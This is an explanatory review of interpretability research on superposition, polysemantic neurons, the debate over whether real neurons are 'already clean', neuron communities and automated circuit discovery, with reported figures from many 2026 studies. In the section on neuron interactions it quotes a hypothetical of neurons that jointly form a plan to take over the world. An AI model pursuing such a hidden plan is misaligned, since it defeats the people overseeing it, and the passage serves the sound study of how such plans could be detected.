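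In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit used a counting argument to find a similar limit on how wide a network must be if its weights can make it compute any chosen list of ANDs, in any order. A list of *k* ANDs has so many possible orders that specifying one takes about *k* log *k* bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width *m* has only about *m*² weights to hold those bits, so *k* can grow no faster than about *m*²/log *m*. Shi and colleagues stress that this limit applies to a design that must handle every task in the family, and that a network built for one task may not need to be as wide.

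The designer's calculation also assumes that the circuits' weights are unrelated to one another and that no circuit uses another's output. Neither assumption fits the GPT-2 circuits described earlier, which use one another's output and share heads between tasks. Sharing heads saves room, but errors from similar circuits can add up, whereas errors from unrelated circuits would partly cancel.

### Whether training finds such solutions

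A hand-built network shows that a solution exists, but gradient descent may not find it. In a much-discussed test case, a network with 50 neurons was trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argued in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the advantage came from a flaw in the set-up. A connection around the neurons had mixed a little of every other input into each target. When they removed this mixing, the network did no better than the one that ignores half its inputs. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the mixing.

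*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) kept the corrected task but changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. With squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5. With the fourth power it adds four times as much, so the loss heavily penalizes ignoring half the inputs. The new networks handled all 100 inputs about equally well, with a loss roughly 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half of them.

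Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained most of how the network did it. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 of these sets. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the one for the second input in every pair they tried. The outputs were too small (about 0.81 times the correct size, according to Shi and colleagues) because shrinking every output also reduces its leakage into the others.

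This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a shared solution, but developers don't train language models on the fourth power of the error. Sharing also doesn't depend only on the loss, since the absolute-value networks shared neurons under squared error. More importantly, all these networks have a single hidden layer, so they don't have the hand-built network's hardest problem, which is noise that builds up between layers.

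There is some indirect evidence that language models compute in superposition. To do so over many layers, a model needs to suppress small errors without suppressing real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for this kind of error correction by disturbing a model's activations. If it exists, a change along one feature should have more effect than a change of the same size spread over many features. The researchers found this pattern for directions that several methods identify as likely features, but not for random directions. The result fits the theory, but a network might respond this way for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's computation happens in superposition.

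### What sharing would mean for a researcher

If real networks worked like the hand-built one, a neuron's meaning would depend on which circuit was active. Each neuron in the example serves 20 circuits, so the inputs that activate it could be of 20 unrelated kinds. To tell which circuit was responsible on a given input, a researcher would have to look at which other neurons were active at the same time.

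Ablating that neuron would reveal little. If all the circuits are active equally often, then on about 95 per cent of inputs none of the neuron's 20 circuits is in use. On the rest, the affected circuit typically loses one of the ten copies of one small neuron, which lowers the reading of that small neuron by a tenth. Ablating all 40 neurons of a circuit would stop the circuit but could also weaken a reading in up to 760 others.

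Weights would be misleading too. In the three-feature model, *W*ᵀ*W* has nine entries, which give the strength of the connection from each feature to each reading. The network's only task is to return each feature unchanged, and the three entries of 1 do this by connecting each feature to its own reading. The other six entries are −0.5 and have no function. We can tell the two kinds apart in the toy model because we know the task. In a language model, a researcher who finds a connection between two features can't tell from its strength alone whether it has a function.

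Finding a function in a layer's activations also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues report that Hänni and colleagues showed that, in a suitable layer with random weights, someone who knows the weights can read off the AND of every pair of inputs. The layer wasn't trained to compute those ANDs, and no later layer depends on them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, the trained network has separate features to find even though they share neurons, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for them.

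### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation, but a neuron can be polysemantic even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The simplest example has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two neurons. Before the nonlinear function, one neuron holds (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and the other holds (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Adding the two values and dividing by √2 gives exactly *x*₁, while subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 gives *x*₂. Shi and colleagues use a rotation of this kind to explain why they define superposition by how much feature directions overlap and whether the features can be read back, rather than by what individual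 neurons respond to.

Features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on networks that had enough neurons for every feature, but whose random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features. A penalty that encouraged sparse activations, or noise during training, then kept those features on that neuron.

A calculation may also need a mixture. A network can multiply *x* by *y* with the identity

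*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

and approximate each square with a few neurons. Some of those neurons will be active when either *x* or *y* is large. They may look polysemantic to a researcher who varies one input at a time, but the sum is exactly the quantity they need.

How cleanly a network's features can be separated depends on why they share neurons. If the features are merely rotated, a single change of coordinates separates all of them without error, but no such change exists for features in superposition, because there are more of them than perpendicular directions. Adding neurons would give features in superposition more room, but it wouldn't necessarily separate features that share a neuron by chance. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. Researchers also disagree about how much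 real neurons mix features.

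## Are the neurons of real networks as tangled as was thought?

Until late 2026, many interpretability researchers believed that real neurons often mix unrelated features. Their evidence included two examples from the image classifier InceptionV1 and two low counts of interpretable neurons in language models. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the examples and that better tools give much higher counts. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had helped produce much of the earlier evidence, as a co-author of *Zoom In* and the founder of one of the counting projects.

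### The evidence from 2020 and 2023

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explainer from 2023, used it to introduce the problem.

The second example was a circuit. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in one layer that detects cars, but in the next layer the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

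In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, Cammarata's project at OpenAI used a language model to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and even its most generous measure counted only about 1.7 per cent of them as interpretable. These low results may mean that the neurons mix unrelated things, or that the tools and raters failed to see what the inputs that activated a neuron had in common.

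### The rereading of InceptionV1

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle have one. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also fires for the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit it. The same article says Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

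If he is right, the neuron is a shape detector that the cat and car circuits both need. The earlier interpretation was that the two circuits interfere with each other. His interpretation would make the neuron easier to understand, but ablating it could still impair the recognition of both cats and cars.

Cammarata objects that in the second example, no later neuron reads the car feature back out of the dog neurons. Without that step, the circuit is not evidence that the network was storing the car feature there. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published one with the right structure. That doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, but a single circuit was always weak evidence for a claim about networks in general.

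He also retrained InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which he blames on weak tools and on an architecture that made the later layers "overflow". He kept the model's size and training data but adopted newer architectural changes designed to help deep networks learn. He judged 99 to 100 per cent of the new last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars.

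This differs from the toy models of superposition, which packed unrelated features together when they ran short of room. The data may explain the difference. Most of the toy features had nothing in common, so those networks had no coarser feature to use instead. A network without room for separate detectors of vans and hatchbacks can still detect cars.

The improved networks show that an image classifier's neurons don't have to mix unrelated things, but they can't show why the original network's neurons looked mixed. To find out why, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. He reports that they developed reasonable, related meanings.

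Cammarata calls this growth "recursive generalization". A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to related patterns, and from those to others. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

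People can find a common thread in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary on the essay, gives the example of an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all made in Italy. Such a label is only useful if it predicts new cases, so other Italian products should activate the neuron and a red sports car from Japan should not. The V-shape reading passes a modest test of this kind, because it accounts for the pool table and the dobermann as well as the cats and cars.

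### Counting jobs in language models

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons that use ReLU have no negative activations, but many current language models use neurons that multiply two weighted sums of their inputs:

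activation = *f*(gate sum) × (second sum)

The function *f* returns a value close to zero when the gate sum is well below zero, so the gate largely determines whether the neuron is active. The second sum can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream, which pushes the stream along *w* when the activation is positive and along −*w* when it is negative.

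Neurons look less tangled if we count each pole separately. A neuron that responds to French verbs at one pole and rainfall at the other then counts as two poles with one function each. This is reasonable for someone who wants to interpret the model, because the two functions have opposite effects on the stream. It is less helpful for someone who wants to edit the model, because ablating the neuron removes both functions.

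Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job, and especially on how far down the range of activations a researcher looks. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. His tools also sometimes made neurons look more tangled than they were. They counted some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because they used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". In the small samples he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent for strong activations. He advises against treating any such score as precise.

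The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures can't be compared directly, because the model, the unit and the standard all changed. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL alone. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, now working with modern AI tools, reckons that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all of the increase from 1.7 per cent must come from better tools or a looser definition, though the figures alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

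Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda and Cammarata could disagree about whether the Titanic neuron has one meaning even if they agreed on all of its activations.

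Other neurons seem hard to fit under one heading. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits and illustrates it with three neurons from Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Automated descriptions of the three scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 respectively, so a description can score well even when the neuron seems to respond to quite different things. Three neurons chosen as illustrations don't show how common this is, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons.

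### The companion paper and the question of sparsity

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical study published on 10 November 2026 by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. It studies what a neuron does by grouping the subcircuits that include it into "modes". Some neurons have one mode, some have mostly one, and some have several. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

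They also test their descriptions on several tasks, including detecting a neuron's activations, simulating them, and synthesising inputs for it. This partly addresses the concern that labels are invented after the fact. But the descriptions work for strong activations, and much of the dispute over definitions is about weak ones.

Their sparsity figures come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many smaller blocks, or experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always on. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert alone and kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the selected experts, setting the rest to zero. With 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8 per cent) kept in each layer, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

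These details come from a critical follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong under a pseudonym, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. In the four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share of neurons falls as the models grow. In Gemma 3, it drops from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rises steeply:

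| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In the study, inneratom-ai also questions whether mixture-of-experts models are a fair test. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The same may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because its choice of expert depends much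 less on what the token is. So far, inneratom-ai has not checked that model.

Despite its title, this study doesn't contradict the 90 per cent figure. It measures how many neurons a prediction needs, whereas Cammarata counts how many jobs each neuron has, and a model could need 286,000 neurons with one clear job each. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim. Sparsity doesn't show that each neuron has one job either. In the hand-built network of the previous section, most neurons were inactive on any given input, yet each served 20 unrelated circuits. The audit is better evidence against such sharing in real networks, because 20 circuits sharing a neuron would activate it about equally strongly, and even a lenient rater would notice.

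### Neurons compared with learned features

Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues work at the same company, so results from elsewhere are especially valuable as evidence. Some came before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers had often assumed that neuron circuits would be too large to be useful, and that they therefore needed learned features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora, Wu and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps and could change the answer by adjusting them.

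Some learned features may closely match neurons the network already has. A transcoder is a second network that imitates an MLP block with a wider set of features, few of which are active at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of these features are "neurons in disguise". Features also vary when researchers retrain a transcoder from different random starting weights, and the variation is concentrated among features that don't match a neuron. However, earlier evaluations cited in the same paper gave learned features higher interpretability scores than neurons. A neuron can therefore be a good unit for tracing a circuit even if a learned feature is easier to describe.

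How tangled neurons appear also depends on whether researchers examine their inputs or their outputs. Most earlier work looked at the inputs that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the residual stream. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

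Superposition could still be common in the residual stream. AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors has argued that it occurs there rather than in the MLP neurons. Her view is plausible because far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to 4,096 dimensions, so their outputs would overlap even if each neuron wrote one clear concept. A model can therefore have clean neurons and still have interference between its circuits.

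### Whether readable neurons make interactions readable

Nanda objects more broadly that a full explanation has to cover how neurons work together. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labeling each neuron accurately would not reveal the plan.

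A small calculation shows what the labels leave out. Suppose two neurons, A and B, are each active (1) half the time, independently, and a later output is 1 only when both are active. The best prediction that adds up a separate contribution from each neuron is

output ≈ *A*/2 + *B*/2 − 1/4

This gives 0.75 when A and B are both active, 0.25 when only one is, and −0.25 when neither is. It captures two-thirds of the variation in the output, but not the rule that produces it. If the model also has a neuron C that fires only when both are active, the output equals C.

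*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) shows the same effect in small transformers compiled from known programs. Some of these transformers detect one particular token followed by another. An additive model was enough to describe this computation when the researchers used all the program's variables, including the finished detector, but they needed an interaction between the current and previous tokens when they used only those two. Readable neurons therefore help most where one neuron has already combined the relevant signals. Where the combination is spread over several neurons, researchers have to test them together.

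Researchers may have many combinations of neurons to test. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 14,000 neurons per token, which form about 98 million pairs, and the largest needs 286,000, which form about 41 billion. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but researchers can't tell which ones do from a list of individual labels. Cammarata is more optimistic. He compares the task to a crossword, in which every answer narrows down the ones that cross it, so a whole network might be easier to understand than a part chosen in advance.

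Another Goodfire team has looked for groups of neurons directly. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B in four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the predicted next token, and kept the top five in each layer.
2. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
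3. A clustering algorithm divided the linked neurons into "communities".
4. On new prompts, they ablated a community to see whether the prediction needed it. They then ablated all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that are almost always important, to see whether the community was enough.

One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured each ablation's effect by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. Ablating the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping those six and four of the almost-always-important neurons, and ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave 0.053.

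Within this group, the neurons compensate for one another. The researchers tested all 64 on/off combinations of the group's six neurons on 100 prompts, with all other neurons in the six layers switched off. The strongest neuron alone reduced the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing it, or any other single neuron, from the full group changed almost nothing. Removing the strongest neuron together with one particular partner raised the divergence from 0.06 to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. In a different community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing just one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Even after correctly labelling every neuron in both groups, a researcher would still need these experiments to learn which ones the model can do without.

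The method found thousands of communities, but they account for a small part of what the model does. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one community of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. For at least 12 layers, the share was 3.3 per cent. The largest class of communities, 42.3 per cent, handles common phrases such as "make up", while retrieval and computation make up 3.7 per cent. Shilov and colleagues note that their method can miss groups, especially those that work across several positions in the text, so the true coverage may be higher. Each run of the clustering algorithm assigns a neuron to only one community, so the results can't show how many neurons different behaviours share, which a researcher would need to know before changing one behaviour.

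### Whether readable neurons make edits local

A neuron with one clear output can still serve many circuits. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John". The model uses it to name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Ablating the neuron to remove the first fact risks weakening the second, though the two facts are otherwise unrelated.

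Arithmetic is a similar case. Shilov and colleagues cite work that traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The model uses this mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions about hours, weekdays and months. By the standard of Kumar and colleagues, this is good organisation, because the model learns addition once. It also means an edit to how the model counts months could affect its sums.

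Facts pose the opposite difficulty, because one fact depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers could follow how the model recalled it. But a neuron for a related concept probably helps the model recall other facts too, so changing enough neurons to remove one fact may also damage related facts.

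Readable neurons are still useful to someone who has to make an edit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Comparing neurons before and after further training could also help an auditor find hidden behaviours. That training tended to reuse functions the neurons already had, so later behaviours share more parts with earlier ones. A good label can at least show an editor where to look for side effects. For example, someone who knows that a neuron adds "John" can check other facts about people called John. But the label has to describe the right thing, and the automated description of that neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John.

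## Can one task's circuit be told apart from another's?

Someone who wants to edit one behaviour first has to find its circuit. That circuit is useful only if most of its parts recur across examples of the task and differ from the parts that other tasks need. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent and circuits made of neurons are specific, but neither kind is both. Other recent work questions whether a task has a single circuit.

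### How researchers find circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit by hand, one group of heads at a time. An automated search needs only a set of prompts for the task and a corrupted version of each, such as the same kind of sum with different numbers. A program could patch each component in turn and record how much the probability of the right answer changes, but this takes a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

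Attribution methods estimate all these effects together. For a component with activation *a*, the estimate is

effect ≈ (*a* on the corrupted prompt − *a* on the original prompt) × slope

where the slope is how fast the log-probability of the right answer rises as *a* increases. If *a* is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the slope is −0.4, patching should change the log-probability by about 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. One backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient in training, gives the slope for every component.

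The estimate assumes the slope stays the same between 2 and 5. If the slope is zero at 2 but steep beyond 3, the component gets a score of zero even though patching it would change the output. EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the slope with a signal that it passes back through the layers, keeping the total the same from one layer to the next.

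Other methods find circuits by removing parts of the model. ACDC, one of the best known, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It cuts each connection in turn and leaves it out if the output barely changes.

Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and RelP on 1,000 prompts per task. In their main results, they kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of components on each prompt. A task's circuit then consisted of the components that made the cut on at least half of the prompts. To test whether the circuit was necessary, they ablated it and measured accuracy on new prompts. Removing many components does some damage whichever ones they are, so they compared the circuit with a random set of other components of the same size and type:

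necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90 per cent right, 75 per cent with the random set removed and 30 per cent with the circuit removed, the necessity is 0.5. The score can be too low if other components make up for the loss.

A sufficiency test does the opposite and ablates everything outside the circuit. The result can depend on which connections are kept. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it restores connections that the circuit doesn't include.

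### Recurring circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani chose six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters.

They measured consistency by reuse, the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy when they ablated its own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means that ablating another task's circuit hurts accuracy about as much, on average, as ablating the task's own.

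| Circuit made of | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Setting activations to an average instead of zero gave the same pattern. The gaps were then 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

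Circuits for different tasks are hard to tell apart partly because MLP blocks are such large units. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and each block contains 9,216 neurons. A circuit made of the top 10 per cent of components has about 24 of them, and under EAP-IG nearly all of these are MLP blocks, whatever the task. The circuits for Boolean logic and for names were identical. The necessity scores for Gemma are also hard to interpret, because too few blocks remain outside the circuit to form a properly matched random set.

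But the size of the blocks can't be the whole explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, heads make up at least half of every EAP-IG circuit, and the specificity gap is still about zero. Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one circuit. For most tasks, ablating the exclusive parts hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to. Addition was an exception: ablating its exclusive parts cut accuracy on addition by 95 per cent but on the other tasks by only 25 per cent.

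All six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to the digits in a sum, the true-or-false values in a logic problem and the names in the name task. These look like general-purpose parts, so heavy overlap between two circuits, like the overlap Merullo and colleagues found, is weak evidence by itself that the tasks share a method.

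The problem with neurons is that so few recur across prompts. Chance doesn't explain the ones that do, because a neuron selected at random on a tenth of the prompts would almost never be selected on half. Ablating the recurring neurons also does a lot of damage on most tasks. But they make up only about 4 per cent of the neurons that the method scores as important on a typical prompt.

The name task suggests one reason for this. Ablating its neuron circuit did not reduce the models' accuracy. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across sentences left accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas ablating each sentence's own top features made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name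 differ from sentence to sentence. Reuse can therefore be low even when the model uses the same method each time, because if some units stand for particular names, that method will use different units for "Mary" and "Alice".

Learned features did not resolve the trade-off either. Across the six tasks in Gemma 2 2B, their average reuse was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons and at least 91 per cent for heads and blocks. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and a tenth of the size.

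Li and Subramani also followed circuits of heads and blocks through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model whose developers released intermediate versions. They used a stricter rule here, which required a component to be selected on 95 per cent of prompts. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of a run of about 4 trillion, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task, and fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, reuse for addition was between 7 and 19 per cent. The early circuits are very unlikely to be stable mechanisms for these tasks, because the model still performed at about chance on most of them. A circuit can recur across prompts simply because the same components have large effects on almost any text.

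### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose a model has 100 components, and the circuits for two tasks contain ten each. If the circuits share six, they contain 14 different components in total, so the index is 6/14, or 0.43. Two random sets of ten would share one component on average, which gives 1/19, or about 0.05.

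On this measure, the choice of method matters more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani compared the circuits of heads and blocks that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task in the same model, and the average index was 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Circuits of equal size would share about 37 per cent of their components at the first value and 72 per cent at the second. RelP's circuits for different tasks averaged about 0.38, which is also higher than the average for the two methods on the same task.

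Two studies that used different methods can therefore report different circuits even if the model does the same thing in both. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap under either method, except those for the two sets of science questions. But the two methods agree even less on neurons than on larger components, with an index of 0.16 for the same task.

### Several circuits for one task

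If the result depends so much on the method, a task may not have a single circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits by using gradient descent to learn which connections to keep, and penalized connections that an earlier circuit had used. For the name task in GPT-2, this produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, even with all the other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.04). Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

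Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are at work in the normal model, unlike the backup name movers, but their own figures give reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. So the full model can't necessarily fall back on a circuit that can do the task alone. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.

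They then repeated the search 20 times. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But the overlap can only shrink as more circuits are added, and 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share no connections. With only those 11 connections, the model also got more than 90 per cent of the sentences right, so they look very much like a core.

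Three of the connections were enough for 86.7 per cent. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The head is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, which make the names they attend to less likely. In this chain, the head receives information about what to copy but none about where to attend. It probably spreads its attention evenly and so suppresses "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". If so, the three connections produce the right name by counting, which is not how the full circuit works.

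Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, so Chen and colleagues conclude that none is indispensable. But removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When the researchers excluded all three from the start of the search, they found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the whole task. They found accurate circuits without the three connections only after splitting the sentences into two groups by the order of the names.

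Other search methods are also unstable. ACDC gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads in a layer. An attribution method gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences. A third method was more consistent when its circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.34 under this test, compared with 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the answer right. Some of the variation therefore arises because many different circuits can pass the easier test.

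### Different connections, same computation

Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches give different circuits, but they interpret the differences differently. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. The prompt has six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. They ran ACDC three times on words from each of four frequency ranges and three times on a mixture, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

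At first sight, the models seem to have special circuits for rare words. Circuits from the same frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits from different ranges, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer ranges were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but those from the two more common ranges were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rare words.

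The differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same range and 0.366 for two from different ranges. Makou and colleagues tested the connections that appeared in only one condition by adding them to the connections that all the conditions shared. The average gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain on the connections' own condition, which suggests that they were not very specialised. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy.

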